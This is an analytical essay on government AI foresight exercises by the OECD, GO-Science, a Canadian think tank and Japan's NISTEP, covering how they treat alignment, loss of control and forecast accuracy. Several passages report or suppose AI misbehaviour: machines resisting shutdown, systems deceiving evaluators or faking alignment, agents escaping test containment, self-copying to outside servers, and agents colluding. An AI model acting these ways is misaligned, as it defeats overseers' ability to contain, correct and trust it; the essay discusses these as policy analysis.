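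The report mainly recommends that governments prepare now for human-level or superhuman AI within five years. Its more specific measures fall into two groups. "No regrets" measures, which would help in most futures, include better monitoring of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, stronger cyber defences and limits on AI in major military decisions. Each "necessary bet" matters mainly in one scenario. Those for the rogue superintelligence scenario include emergency off switches and the ability to prevent anyone in the world from building such a system until there is enough evidence that people can control it.

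The usual approach would be to carry out the first group and only prepare the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend starting on both as soon as possible, since a necessary bet may take years to set up and there might be little warning. Their case is strong for measures such as emergency plans, which cost little if the danger never comes. Their case for a worldwide ban needs more support, because a ban would have major drawbacks and would require rival powers to trust each other to comply.

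The report describes its findings as preliminary and itself as a starting point, neither authoritative nor comprehensive, which is fair for one day's work by 30 people. The workshop can show that security officials and AI researchers could discuss loss of control seriously and propose practical measures, but not that the scenarios are likely, because the organisers had chosen them beforehand.

### The OECD's ten risks

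The OECD announced the leaders of its Expert Group on AI Futures at a public forum on 19 April 2023. They were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who directs a research centre on AI that is compatible with human interests; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, who headed strategic foresight at the German labour ministry.

Russell warned in his speech against giving AI systems the wrong objectives. He proposed systems that act in people's interests but remain uncertain about what those interests are. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then no longer reach that goal. If it is unsure what people want, it can treat an attempt to switch it off as a sign that it has misunderstood them, and let them go ahead.

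The forum also included a short scenario exercise, with one future in which highly efficient AI enforces traffic rules, sorts hospital patients by urgency and decides on welfare payments. Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that works on AI, pointed out that a traffic system designed to maximise revenue would make it harder for people to travel and to trust their government. Such a system would work exactly as designed, and the fault would lie in the goal officials had given it. The example shows that alignment can matter in ordinary public services as well as in stories about superintelligence.

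At the time, the OECD was collecting expert opinions on AI's milestones, risks, benefits and possible solutions. The group's later report narrows the field to ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy actions. The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a summary for general readers, lists the risks in this order:

1. Sophisticated cyber threats
2. Manipulation and disinformation
3. Races between competitors who put speed before safety
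4. Misaligned objectives
5. Excessive concentration of power
6. Incidents and disasters in critical systems
7. Invasive surveillance
8. Governments that can't keep up with the technology
9. Opaque systems and unclear accountability
10. Greater inequality

The description of misaligned objectives mentions possible catastrophic consequences, but loss of control has no separate entry. The description's main example is milder, a program that sorts job applications and learns to repeat past discrimination. The actions include clear rules on liability, bans on certain harmful uses, international cooperation against unsafe races, and funding for research on safety and alignment.

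The summary doesn't explain how the experts reduced their material to ten items, or whether the order is a ranking. If it is, the experts considered disinformation more urgent than misalignment, and a finance ministry could reasonably divide its money accordingly, but it would be a mistake to do so on that basis if the order is arbitrary. Publishing the longer list, the number of people who voted and the spread of their votes would settle the matter. GO-Science at least reports that its experts voted for diverse and informative scenarios, and the Canadian report gives a reason for each choice.

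The OECD's format has an advantage over the British scenarios because it puts remedies next to the risks. Alignment research is a fairly obvious remedy for misaligned objectives, as common standards are for unsafe races. GO-Science's scenarios deliberately leave out remedies, so a department that reads them without doing the exercises will learn a lot about the dangers but not how to respond to them.

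### Why these exercises name alignment

The most obvious explanation is that these scenarios are about AI itself. A national survey may cover hundreds of topics, so its panels have to leave room for subjects such as batteries and floods. GO-Science made safety one of five uncertainties about AI, and therefore had to say in every scenario whether the systems behave as intended, even if the answer was reassuring.

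Timing only partly explains which foresight exercises address loss of control. All three exercises took place after ChatGPT had made powerful AI familiar, and the later ones could draw on more evidence. The Canadian report, for instance, cites experiments in which AI systems deceived evaluators or pretended to be aligned. But the American *Global Trends* report had already named runaway AI in 2021. Japan's latest survey was done long enough after ChatGPT's release to include loss of control, and it still didn't clearly do so.

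The choice of participants matters more. Russell has spent years on alignment, and the British team included staff of a government institute that tests advanced AI. People like these raise AI risk without prompting, whereas a panel of telecommunications engineers might never think of it. But a group chosen for its interest in AI risk will probably identify many risks.

The three exercises also share people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Rossi helped lead the OECD group and advised GO-Science on its new edition. Hamish Hobbs moderated the OECD's scenario session in 2023 and later advised GO-Science too. Cass-Beggs ran strategic foresight at the OECD before he moved to CIGI. The British and Canadian scenarios even use the same phrase, predicting "large and sudden shifts" in relative economic power as some adopt AI faster than others. Such overlap is normal in a small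 field, but a mistake or a blind spot could easily pass from one exercise to the next.

Scenarios also don't require agreement about what will happen. An expert who gives loss of control a 5% chance can't express that by choosing a year in a Delphi survey, but can help write a scenario about it while still expecting something else. A median date would hide this sort of concern, but the Canadian paper argues that even a 5% chance of human-level or superhuman AI within five years would justify preparing for it, because so much would be at stake.

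### Comparing the scenarios with 2026

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had reached external systems without permission during testing. The agents were not superintelligent, and their own developers had failed to contain them.

The 2023 British scenarios prepare readers badly for this combination. They associate unsafe AI with open models and give high safety scores to every world with restricted access. One scenario, Knife's Edge, does include a powerful system that is hard to evaluate, but an official reading the scores would have looked for trouble mainly among people who download models and less in the leading companies' own test environments.

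The Canadian scenarios leave a similar gap. They omit the combinations in which people can't control AI below human level, on the reasonable ground that weaker systems should be easier to control. Most of the incidents of 2026 fit those combinations. The Precarious Precipice scenario does mention that people could lose control of agents, and participants worried about agents colluding, but this danger was a secondary point in a scenario whose systems were mostly controllable.

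The 2026 British edition comes closer to what happened. GO-Science published it before that summer's disclosures, but had much more recent evidence than the others. Open Frontier describes rogue systems of modest ability, but links them to open models. Take-Off describes a closed system that apparently tries to copy itself to an outside server, but only after AI becomes superhuman in 2029. The actual events fall somewhere between the two. Neither the British nor the Canadian scenarios include a safety test that itself puts outsiders at risk.

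One shouldn't read too much of Take-Off into the incidents. An agent can cross a boundary without secretly wanting power, either because engineers left a connection open or because it pursued its assigned task past limits that nobody had made clear. Unauthorised access shows that containment failed, but investigators have to find out why the agent used the opening.

The same incidents could also begin two very different scenarios. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead to real progress on safety. In Take-Off, developers repair each fault and the repair appears to work, but the underlying problem remains. A company's announcement that it has fixed the fault would fit either scenario. Outside investigators could better tell them apart by checking whether the behaviour returns in new settings, especially when the agent has no sign that anyone is testing it.

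Five broad stories about AI will resemble something in almost any year, so a partial match with events doesn't show that the scenarios are accurate. The mismatches are more useful, and suggest that the next edition should include a well-intentioned company that keeps its models private but whose agents escape from its tests.

### When readers mistake a story for a prediction

Critics of scenarios object that a vivid story can change what people expect. A reader who remembers the leaked memo in Take-Off may come to expect it to happen, even though it was invented to make a point. This effect may be stronger for dangers. When GO-Science commissioned a small study of public reactions to its 2023 scenarios, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. An official who has spent an afternoon on a scenario about a deceptive superintelligence could therefore overestimate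 its probability and neglect a more mundane problem, such as biased software in a benefits office.

GO-Science says that its scenarios "are not predictions" and that the real future will contain elements of several of them. It declined to estimate how likely each scenario is. The Canadian report similarly asks readers to consider what they would do if each future occurred, rather than which is most likely.

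The reply is sound in principle, but both documents make it harder to apply. GO-Science wants its scenarios to serve as a "shared baseline" for the whole government, a phrase that many officials would use for their central forecast. Its key findings also include plain predictions, such as that AI capabilities will continue to increase. The Canadian document calls a stall unlikely and says that work on controlling AI isn't on track to be ready in time. Together, these remarks give readers a fairly definite forecast.

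A government eventually has to consider how likely each danger is, because it has to decide how much to spend on it. A scenario is enough to justify a cheap precaution, such as a list of people to call when an AI system escapes. Before a government spends billions or bans a line of research, it needs some idea of how likely the danger is, based on forecasts, experiments and records of past incidents.

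GO-Science asks officials how they would know that one of the scenarios was approaching, and what they would have to measure. For the Take-Off scenario, they could count how often an AI system repeats a dangerous behaviour after its developer has reported fixing it. If the count rose, they would have reason to take the scenario more seriously, whatever probability anyone had given it at the start.

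## How fast AI arrives and which way it develops

Governments can ask about AI's speed (when it will arrive and who is ahead) or its direction (which kinds to develop, for what ends and under whose control). Questions about speed suit questionnaires because hundreds of experts can each give a year, whereas a preference between two designs means little until someone has described both.

### What the survey questions leave open

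These two entries from NISTEP's 2019 list for information technology pull in different directions:

| Topic | Respondents | Importance | Competitiveness | Technical / social date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control that tracks every person and vehicle in a city in real time | 167 | 1.18 | 0.57 | 2027 / 2030 |
| Tools that show people who is sensing their behaviour and give them a say in how the data is used, including deleting it | 69 | 1.25 | 0.12 | 2028 / 2030 |

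According to the table, both should be in use by 2030, and Japan is stronger at the tracking. Officials can use the dates to see when to expect each system and the competitiveness scores to see who is likely to build it. But the experts didn't have to say which kind of city they wanted, and officials can't learn from the table whether the experts would accept the first system without the second, or whether traffic lights could work with a count of vehicles instead of the location of every pedestrian.

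The same list includes a virtual agent, for uses such as reception desks, that people can't easily tell from a human during a few minutes of conversation. The experts gave Japan a competitiveness score of 0.63 on this topic, which puts the agent in the top ten of 107 topics. A designer could equally well build an agent that always makes clear it is a machine. The same company might have both versions ready in the same year, so a date and a competitiveness score would hardly distinguish them, although they have very different consequences for fraud.

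NISTEP used to ask slightly more. *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測の詳細分析* (Yokoo and Koshiba [横尾 and 小柴], 2016) lists the questions from the 2015 survey, in which experts also rated how far each topic called for attention to ethics and social acceptance, and how far research on it had to allow for failure and try several methods, which the survey called uncertainty. Neither rating recorded which version of a technology people wanted, but the uncertainty rating could at least give a ministry reason not to rely on a single design. By 2019 NISTEP had dropped both scales and made ethics one of the policy measures that experts could select.

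### Where direction comes in

The Japanese exercise deals with the direction of development mainly outside its questionnaire on timing. In the latest round, NISTEP used horizon scanning to look for futures that could happen and "visioning" to identify futures that people would like. For the visioning, it surveyed members of the public and drew narratives from their answers. This division of labour is sensible, since engineers have no special authority on what kind of society others should want. But it also means that the public describes the goals while researchers separately estimate when the technologies will arrive.

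Backcasting should connect these goals to the technologies by working backward from them. NISTEP's *Comparative Analysis of Backcast and Forecast in S&T Foresight 2019* found that it turned up technologies people already associated with well-known social problems, along with digital ones the media often cover, but tended to miss basic technologies whose use in society is hard to picture. Much AI safety research fits that description. For example, a theory of why a trained network generalises is much harder to picture in daily life than a robot that helps an elderly person out of bed, even if the robot's safety depends on that theory.

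The choice of topics probably matters most, because it sets a direction before any expert answers. One 2019 topic, which scored 1.24 for importance, describes unstaffed factories, shops, warehouses and home deliveries. Another, which scored 0.93, describes service industries where staff do only what people are good at, and covers ways to improve both productivity and the quality of their work. A shop can't fully follow both plans. But different groups of experts rated the two topics, so the 0.31 gap doesn't show that anyone compared them and preferred the unstaffed shop.

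NISTEP's general report of March 2026 chooses a direction for AI by proposing, as Koiwai describes, AI and robots that deliberately stop short of full automation. This treats a system that does 70% of a job as a finished product, with a different purpose from a system that does the whole job. The proposal makes little sense if AI development is judged only by its speed, because the 70% system would then normally count as an early stage of full automation, and a country that stopped there would seem to have fallen behind.

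Under NISTEP's proposal, somebody still has to decide which tasks people keep and who pays for them. If one logistics firm leaves route planning to its drivers and a competitor automates it at lower cost, the first firm will probably lose customers unless the drivers' judgement saves money elsewhere or the government sets a rule for both firms. A government that likes the idea would therefore have to use procurement, labour law or subsidies, and the design preference would then become a political issue.

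An earlier NISTEP exercise came closer to the question of control. In *科学技術予測の深化とグローバル展開*, Saito, Yokoo and colleagues (斎藤 and 横尾, 2016) describe a March 2016 workshop where 35 participants from 15 countries wrote scenarios for 2030. One group worked on disasters, using nuclear accidents, landslides and earthquakes as examples. It sorted its scenarios into four worlds by how much control technology gives people and how well society learns. The worlds had titles such as "Hope and wisdom" and "Naïve darkness".

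The first axis is mostly about using technology to control disasters, as with earthquake-resistant buildings. In the nuclear example, it becomes control over the technology itself, ranging from high safety standards to radioactive contamination. Under learning, the group listed nuclear accountability and fast emergency decisions at the high end, and unenforced building laws, political deadlock and cronyism at the low end.

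The grid would transfer well to AI, although it had nothing to do with AI. With high control and poor learning, for example, a company could switch off any of its AI agents within seconds, but regulators would never see its incident reports, so the next company would repeat the same mistake. Respondents to a Delphi survey estimate when a given technology will arrive. The workshop instead set the year and had participants consider how people would live with the technology, so they could discuss control without first agreeing on when anything would arrive.

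### How accurate the dates have been

Questions about how fast AI will arrive get more prominence than the reliability of their answers justifies. In 2019 the experts expected AI that could generate text, images and sound natural enough that nobody would find them odd by 2027, and its use in Japanese society by 2029. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Kishimoto and Tomizawa recall that it was free, open to anyone and so fluent that it felt like talking to a person, and that its use spread very quickly from the start of 2023. That spring the photographer Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated image and then declined the prize. A song with imitated voices of the singers Drake and the Weeknd also spread on streaming services before they removed it.

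The experts expected the technology to take eight years, and it took about four. The exact year is debatable, because image generators in 2022 often drew hands with too many fingers. The experts also expected another two years to pass before there was a usable product, which would be normal for a robot that someone has to manufacture and sell. Image generators could be released on a website, so that gap almost disappeared, and the public was using them about six years earlier than expected.

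OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, on 14 February 2019, six days before NISTEP opened its first round. The company held back the full version because it feared misuse.

Many of the experts may have expected an early arrival. They chose among five-year periods, and a published median of 2027 lies near the start of the 2026–2030 period. If, hypothetically, 40% had answered "2025 or earlier" and another 40% had chosen 2026–2030, the middle respondent would fall a quarter of the way into that period, which gives 2027. So a large minority could have been right even with a median of 2027.

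One topic, picked because it turned out so dramatically, is not a fair test of the whole survey. The experts forecast AI that writes, tests and debugs software for 2029. Programmers could buy a tool that generated code in 2022, but the topic also required a leap in productivity and a single place to find the world's open-source modules, so it is harder to say that it came early. The experts also forecast home delivery without people by 2029, which may well prove too optimistic. The software forecasts seem to have been too late and some of those for machines that operate in the street too early, and knowing this is more useful to a ministry than a single error rate.

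NISTEP's ninth survey, in 2009 and 2010, included a check of old topics. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese think tank, analyses the results in *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*. With partial successes counted, about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys had come true, but the picture after exactly 20 years is less flattering:

| Survey | Checked in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
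|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realised topics fell from 28% to 10%, but the experts had not necessarily become worse at forecasting, because the topics had become harder. Experts expected 24% of the topics in the first survey to be realised fairly soon, compared with fewer than 2% in the fifth. Later panels also included more topics about technologies spreading through society. That spread depends on much besides engineering, and assessors tend to mark such topics as partly realised.

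A realisation rate is also a poor test of the accuracy of forecast dates. It measures only whether something happened within 20 years, so generative AI will count as a success for the 2019 survey, even though it came years earlier than forecast and left officials much less time to prepare. The rate also does not cover technologies that the panels left out.

The second round of a Delphi survey can obscure forecasts that a technology will arrive early. According to Yokoo and Koshiba, experts in the 2015 survey who first named 2020 or earlier often moved their forecast back, commonly by two years and sometimes by five. Those who named a year after 2030 tended to bring it forward, often by five years or more. This convergence can correct careless answers, but it can also hide well-informed ones. Yokoo and Koshiba cite a survey conducted a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors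 in 1986. Some respondents suggested that such materials might arrive soon, but their view was lost in the combined result. For this reason, NISTEP based its 2015 analysis on the first round. It returned to publishing second-round results in 2019.

### What 21 months means for AI

Even an accurate forecast can be out of date by the time officials read it. NISTEP opened the first round of its latest survey on 20 June 2024 and published its general report on 6 March 2026, almost 21 months later. That was about 18 months after the second round was due to end, in mid-September 2024. The Delphi results were available sooner, in May 2025.

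One rough way to see what such a delay means is to look at the length of task that AI systems can complete. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long each of a set of tasks takes a skilled person, and then finds the length at which a given model succeeds half the time. METR's long-run estimate was that this length doubled about every seven months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the more recent pace at a little over four months, using the stricter standard of 80% success. The growth over any delay is

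growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ months per doubling)

Over 21 months, doubling every seven months gives an 8-fold increase, while doubling every four months gives about a 38-fold increase.

| Delay | Months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round opens to Delphi results | 11 | 3 times | 7 times |
| Planned end of second round to general report | 18 | 6 times | 23 times |
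| First round opens to general report | 21 | 8 times | 38 times |

If AI could complete a one-hour task when the experts began to answer, then by the time the general report appeared it could complete one that takes a working day, or nearly a working week. An expert asked about AI in offices would probably have answered differently at those two times.

The calculation has serious limits, and its result depends heavily on the trend one chooses. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days, which would mean about 130-fold growth over the full delay. Two months later it corrected its method and cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length.

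The measure also covers mainly software and similar computer work with a clear test of success. An AI that fails half the time may be of little use in a hospital pharmacy. Being able to do tasks 38 times as long doesn't make a system 38 times as capable or as dangerous. The measure doesn't show whether the system does what its users want, so it is an example of the speed framing.

The delay also matters much less for most of the survey. The 21 months a report took did not make river embankments more likely to fail, and a picture of the society people want in 2050 shouldn't change with each new AI model. The forecast dates for AI, however, become outdated quickly, so NISTEP could publish them as soon as the second round ends and ask a few dozen of the AI questions again every year. It has already run an extra survey in 2021, after the pandemic began, in which experts' rating of the importance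 of a portable sensor for infections rose from 1.00 to 1.44, as Koiwai notes. NISTEP might have learned as much by asking again about generated text and images in 2023.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A government that waits for reliable evidence about a technology's effects may no longer be able to change the technology. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to alter, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs altering. By the time the effects are clear, firms have invested in it and people have arranged their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on motor cars, whose members worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

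Leaded petrol shows how hard it can be to change a technology at a late stage. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s, and engines, refineries and filling stations came to depend on it. Doctors knew that lead was poisonous, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

National foresight mostly offers better forecasting, but Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast social effects well enough. He recommended choosing technologies that people can still correct after a mistake. Such a technology shows its faults quickly, comes in small units instead of one huge system, and can be replaced without rebuilding everything around it. By this standard, a benefits office that adopts AI would do better to keep its paper procedure working and stay able to switch suppliers within a month than to dismiss its caseworkers and build all its records around a single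 company's model.

The dilemma is worse for AI if the easy stage is short. For generative AI, that whole stage may have fallen between two of Japan's full surveys. In 2019 the experts thought the technology was years away, and few saw a need for new rules. The only update before the next full survey was a 2021 follow-up, prompted by the pandemic. When NISTEP published the next full set of Delphi results in 2025, people had been using generative AI at work and at school for more than two years. By then the government had lost the chance to act before anyone depended on the technology, though it isn't too late to change how companies label generated images or train their models.

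### Stirling's case for debating direction

Collingridge advised on how to keep a choice open, but Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, is more interested in who makes it. In *Direction, Distribution and Diversity!* (2009), he argues that public debate treats innovation as a race along a single track. Officials ask how fast the country is moving and who is ahead, but they seldom ask which direction it is taking, who decided on that direction and why.

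He starts from the claim that several paths are usually open at once. A country could, for example, meet its energy needs with reactors, wind farms or better-insulated houses. An early advantage then tends to grow. The option that attracts money first becomes cheaper, engineers train for it, standards are based on it, and the firms that sell it gain influence over the next decision. It may therefore win without being the best option, and later seem to have been the only one. People who believe there is only one path will also see its critics as opponents of progress, when those critics may simply want a different technology.

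Stirling doesn't want experts to pick the right path and announce it. In *Keep it complex* (2010), he recommends that they report how their conclusions depend on their assumptions, so that a minister can see where the value judgement lies. A small invented example shows how this could work for NISTEP's proposal about partial automation. Suppose experts score two ways to run a warehouse from 0 to 10:

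| Design | Output | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 9 | 2 |
| Partial automation | 6 | 8 |

Let *w* be the weight on output and 1 − *w* the weight on oversight. Full automation then scores 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 7*w*, and partial automation scores 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 2*w*. The scores are equal when *w* = 2/3, so full automation scores higher only if output matters more than twice as much as oversight. Experts could supply the scores, but a parliament or the public should decide whether output matters that much. A single importance rating combines the scores with the weights, so readers cannot see either one.

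### Objections to steering

The most serious objection is that delay also does harm. If a country spends three years debating the right kind of AI for hospitals, patients go without whatever that AI could have done for them in the meantime. Japan and Korea also have shrinking workforces, so a slow start may leave old people there without care. Stirling could reply that a debate about direction needn't stop work on every path, and that building the wrong system first wastes time too. This reply holds when the options are cheap to pursue side by side, but it is weaker for large AI models, since few countries can afford to train even one at the frontier.

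A second objection is that speed comes first, because only the leading countries get to choose a direction and the rest have to take what they build. The 2019 survey offers some support. NISTEP's experts gave Japan −0.59 for competitiveness on a topic describing a world where nearly all business runs on a few global platforms. Japanese shops that sell through a foreign platform have little say in how it ranks them or what data it collects. But a state with a large market can set conditions for technology it didn't invent. The European Union has few of the largest internet companies, yet its data protection law changed how those companies treat users far beyond Europe. Such a state will have more trouble, though, influencing how a foreign laboratory trains its models or tests them before release.

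Governments also have a mixed record of steering technology. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project on "fifth-generation" computers, which were to reason by logical inference. The researchers built working machines, but the industry moved to cheaper general-purpose computers, and the later advances in AI came from neural networks. The ministry had considered which direction AI should take, but it chose the wrong one. This is a good argument against choosing a single path early, but not against Stirling's view that governments should support several. It also shows why a survey should record how uncertain experts are about which way AI will develop, as well as when it will arrive.

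General-purpose AI is harder to steer than warehouse technology. The same model can help a chemist find a drug or a poison, so a government can't fund only a beneficial version. It can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. Funding tests that reveal hidden faults, or ways to trace a generated video to its source, could make those tools available sooner without slowing anything else down. This answers part of the complaint about delay, but it works only if the safeguards can catch up, and their developers have much less time when AI is improving quickly.

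### The 2026 dispute over pace

In September 2026, some of the people who set the pace of AI described it as a decision, whereas a realisation date makes it look like something to predict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. According to NDTV, a researcher who had just left Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone.

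By late September, OpenAI had gone beyond statements and paused the training of its latest models after incidents with its agents, the Associated Press reported. An expert forecasting that year's AI progress from past trends could not have accounted for the pause, because it depended on what a few managers decided after something went wrong.

One reason to be careful with these calls is that a company near the front might gain from an agreement that holds its rivals where they are. Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay. The release is consistent with his argument that the industry has to coordinate, because a company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a less cautious one. But it also means that the appeal alone slowed very little. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary, although Meta had delayed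 one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

US President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). Yet on 29 September he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord shows that people who disagree about how fast AI should develop can agree, at least on paper, that someone outside the company should check its systems. Who does the checking and what happens when a system fails are questions about the direction of AI development.

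Foresight organisers could show that the pace of AI development is a choice by making a small change to their questionnaires. For a topic such as an AI that can do most office work, they could ask for one date if developers carry on as they are, and another if no developer may train a more powerful system until outside evaluators have passed the last one. If the medians were 2029 and 2032, the experts would be estimating that the safeguard delays the system by three years. A minister could weigh this delay against the harm that the evaluators might prevent. The organisers would also need to ask for a third date, for the case in which only their own country's companies obey the rule, because a government acting alone could accept the drawbacks of delay and still face the same AI system, built abroad, in 2029.

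## How risks drop out of a foresight exercise

A risk may seem to be missing from a foresight report because the organisers openly excluded it, covered it under another name or never considered it. Readers know to look elsewhere for a risk that was openly excluded, but a search for the usual term won't find one covered under another name. A risk counts as an omission here only if it belongs to the exercise's subject and appears nowhere in its questions or results. Japan's surveys contain clear cases of exclusion and renaming, and several possible omissions.

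### The disasters NISTEP assumed away

In slides for a science ministry committee on 23 May 2019, NISTEP said that year's survey assumed no major change in background conditions, such as a world war, a ruinous disaster or a large shift in the international environment. The survey's scenario writers worked under much the same assumption. The slides also separate the future that science and technology would bring about, which the survey covered, from the futures of other policy areas such as national security.

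The exercise explicitly assumes that no ruinous disaster or international upheaval will occur. This is sensible for most topics, since an expert can't predict when car batteries will become cheap while also allowing for a war that closes the factories. But the assumption excludes much more when the topic is AI, because several of the gravest risks are themselves disasters or upheavals, such as an AI-designed pathogen that kills millions. The experts could still rate the technologies that might lead to such a disaster, but they had to predict when those technologies would arrive in a world where no such disaster happened.

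NISTEP collected extra comments on the scenarios from seven specialists in fields such as law, social design and information security. The staff's summary of their comments includes the view that the work should also consider futures in which major foreseeable problems occur.

In a conference paper that October, NISTEP researchers wrote that they had designed the survey with unclear political and economic conditions in mind. This is consistent with the slides, since one can be unsure about next year's economy and still rule out a world war. But someone who read only the paper could easily think that the survey allowed for severe shocks.

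The COVID-19 pandemic began soon afterwards. According to Koiwai, health and medical topics took four of the top ten places in NISTEP's 2021 follow-up survey. The highest-rated of these was a wearable device that monitors drugs, cancer markers and infections in the body. Only one of the five topics that experts rated highest in 2025 had been in that top ten. Opinions about what a country needs evidently change after a shock, so ratings that assume no shock are a poor guide to preparing for one. NISTEP has relaxed the restriction for its latest scenarios, some of which describe a collapse.

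### A list of hopes

NISTEP selected for desirable things in two steps. In January 2018, about 100 people met in ten groups, and each group proposed five desirable futures for Japan. One of the resulting 50 was a "society that can absorb the unexpected". The panels then wrote topics under a definition that, as in 2025, covered only things people look forward to. A danger could get through both steps only if it was presented as something Japan had overcome.

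The scenarios covered risks a little more. In February 2019, 22 people wrote four of them, all describing societies to aim for, and added points to watch. In a future where people and robots cooperate loosely, one such point is a worldwide panic caused by the misuse of data. The 2019 exercise as a whole therefore did include misuse, but the warning has no date or probability, and an official who read only the 702 topics wouldn't have seen it.

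Most respondents were people who develop technology. For the latest survey, NISTEP again sought people with specialist knowledge of science and technology, and learned societies forwarded its invitation to their members.

The evidence doesn't show whether the gaps come from these respondents or from the questions they were asked. An engineer asked when a detection tool will be ready gives a year, but might give a long and worrying list if asked how the tool could fail. Recruiting more lawyers and ethicists would probably change little if they too were asked about dates and competitiveness. NISTEP could test whether the questions matter by giving half of one panel an extra question about failures and comparing the two halves.

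### When experts converge

NISTEP told the experts it invited in 2024 that the second round was meant to make their answers converge. Convergence can hide how worried some experts are, but it can't remove a topic from the list, because the panels have fixed the list by then.

Suppose 100 experts estimate the chance that an AI system will cause a serious blackout within ten years. Eighty say 1% and twenty say 40%. The median is 1%, so a report that gives only the median makes the danger look negligible. The mean is

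(80 × 1% + 20 × 40%) ÷ 100 = 8.8%

which almost nobody in the group believes. If the twenty run power stations, an official should probably listen to them. If they have all read the same alarming novel, the median is the better guide. Publishing the spread and the reasons for each view would let officials find out which it is. A second round that moves the twenty toward the majority makes this harder.

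### Booms and secrecy

The number of Japanese survey topics that mention AI has risen and fallen with the technology's popularity, and reached zero in 2010. Kishimoto and Tomizawa note that the government's science white papers show the same booms. The survey panels draw on research grants and government documents, so if officials and funders lose interest in a subject, the next panel will see fewer reminders of it.

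An AI boom also helps bring risks into the survey, which added its first topics on explainable AI and on responding to superhuman AI during the latest one. But concern that depends on AI's popularity tends to come late, when people already use the systems.

The effect of secrecy is harder to assess, because outsiders can't read the unpublished draft of *Global Trends* or any follow-up papers that the British defence ministry classified, and these may discuss AI risks. Neither is evidence that anyone removed a particular AI risk for political reasons. Japan's survey relies on open questionnaires, so the way it defines a topic explains its gaps better than secrecy does.

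### What a keyword search misses

Kishimoto and Tomizawa's search misses the Japanese topic on preventing intrusion into control systems and connected devices, because the topic is relevant to AI misuse but does not mention AI. Yet in the first round of 2019 it had the highest provisional importance of all 702 topics, at 1.58. It scored 1.39 in the 2021 follow-up and was still among the top five in 2025.

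Short labels can mislead too. Kishimoto and Tomizawa put two topics from 2025 under preventing disinformation, and the one that scored 79 may well be the successor to the 2019 malware detector, which seems to carry the same label. If so, a count of labels would include one disinformation topic too many and no malware topic. A label can also suggest a safeguard that isn't there. "Ethics review", which scored 73, could mean a check on AI, but it is listed with medical topics and could equally mean AI that helps a hospital committee review research proposals.

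A word search can confirm that a subject is among the topics, but it can't establish that the subject is missing, because the panels may have used a different word. To establish an omission, someone has to read the whole list. Preferably, two people would classify the topics separately and then compare their decisions. This would be manageable for the latest survey, in which NISTEP set about 836 topics in 71 subfields. At a minute per topic, each reader would need about 14 hours.

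### The MIT–Queensland study

The reader would also need a list of risks to check against. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, provides one. It uses 24 types of risk from an earlier review of 74 frameworks. A group of 272 experts from 37 countries rated these risks over three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

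For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. If an expert gave the levels 5, 10, 30, 35 and 20 points, the average severity would be

0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.55

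Because the 20% chance of catastrophe appears alongside the average, an expert can report a small chance of disaster while expecting a milder outcome.

The experts did this once for business as usual and once for a world where governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with precautions |
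|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can, for instance, deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from criminals, misalignment or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. The risks' average severities are so close that their ranking means little.

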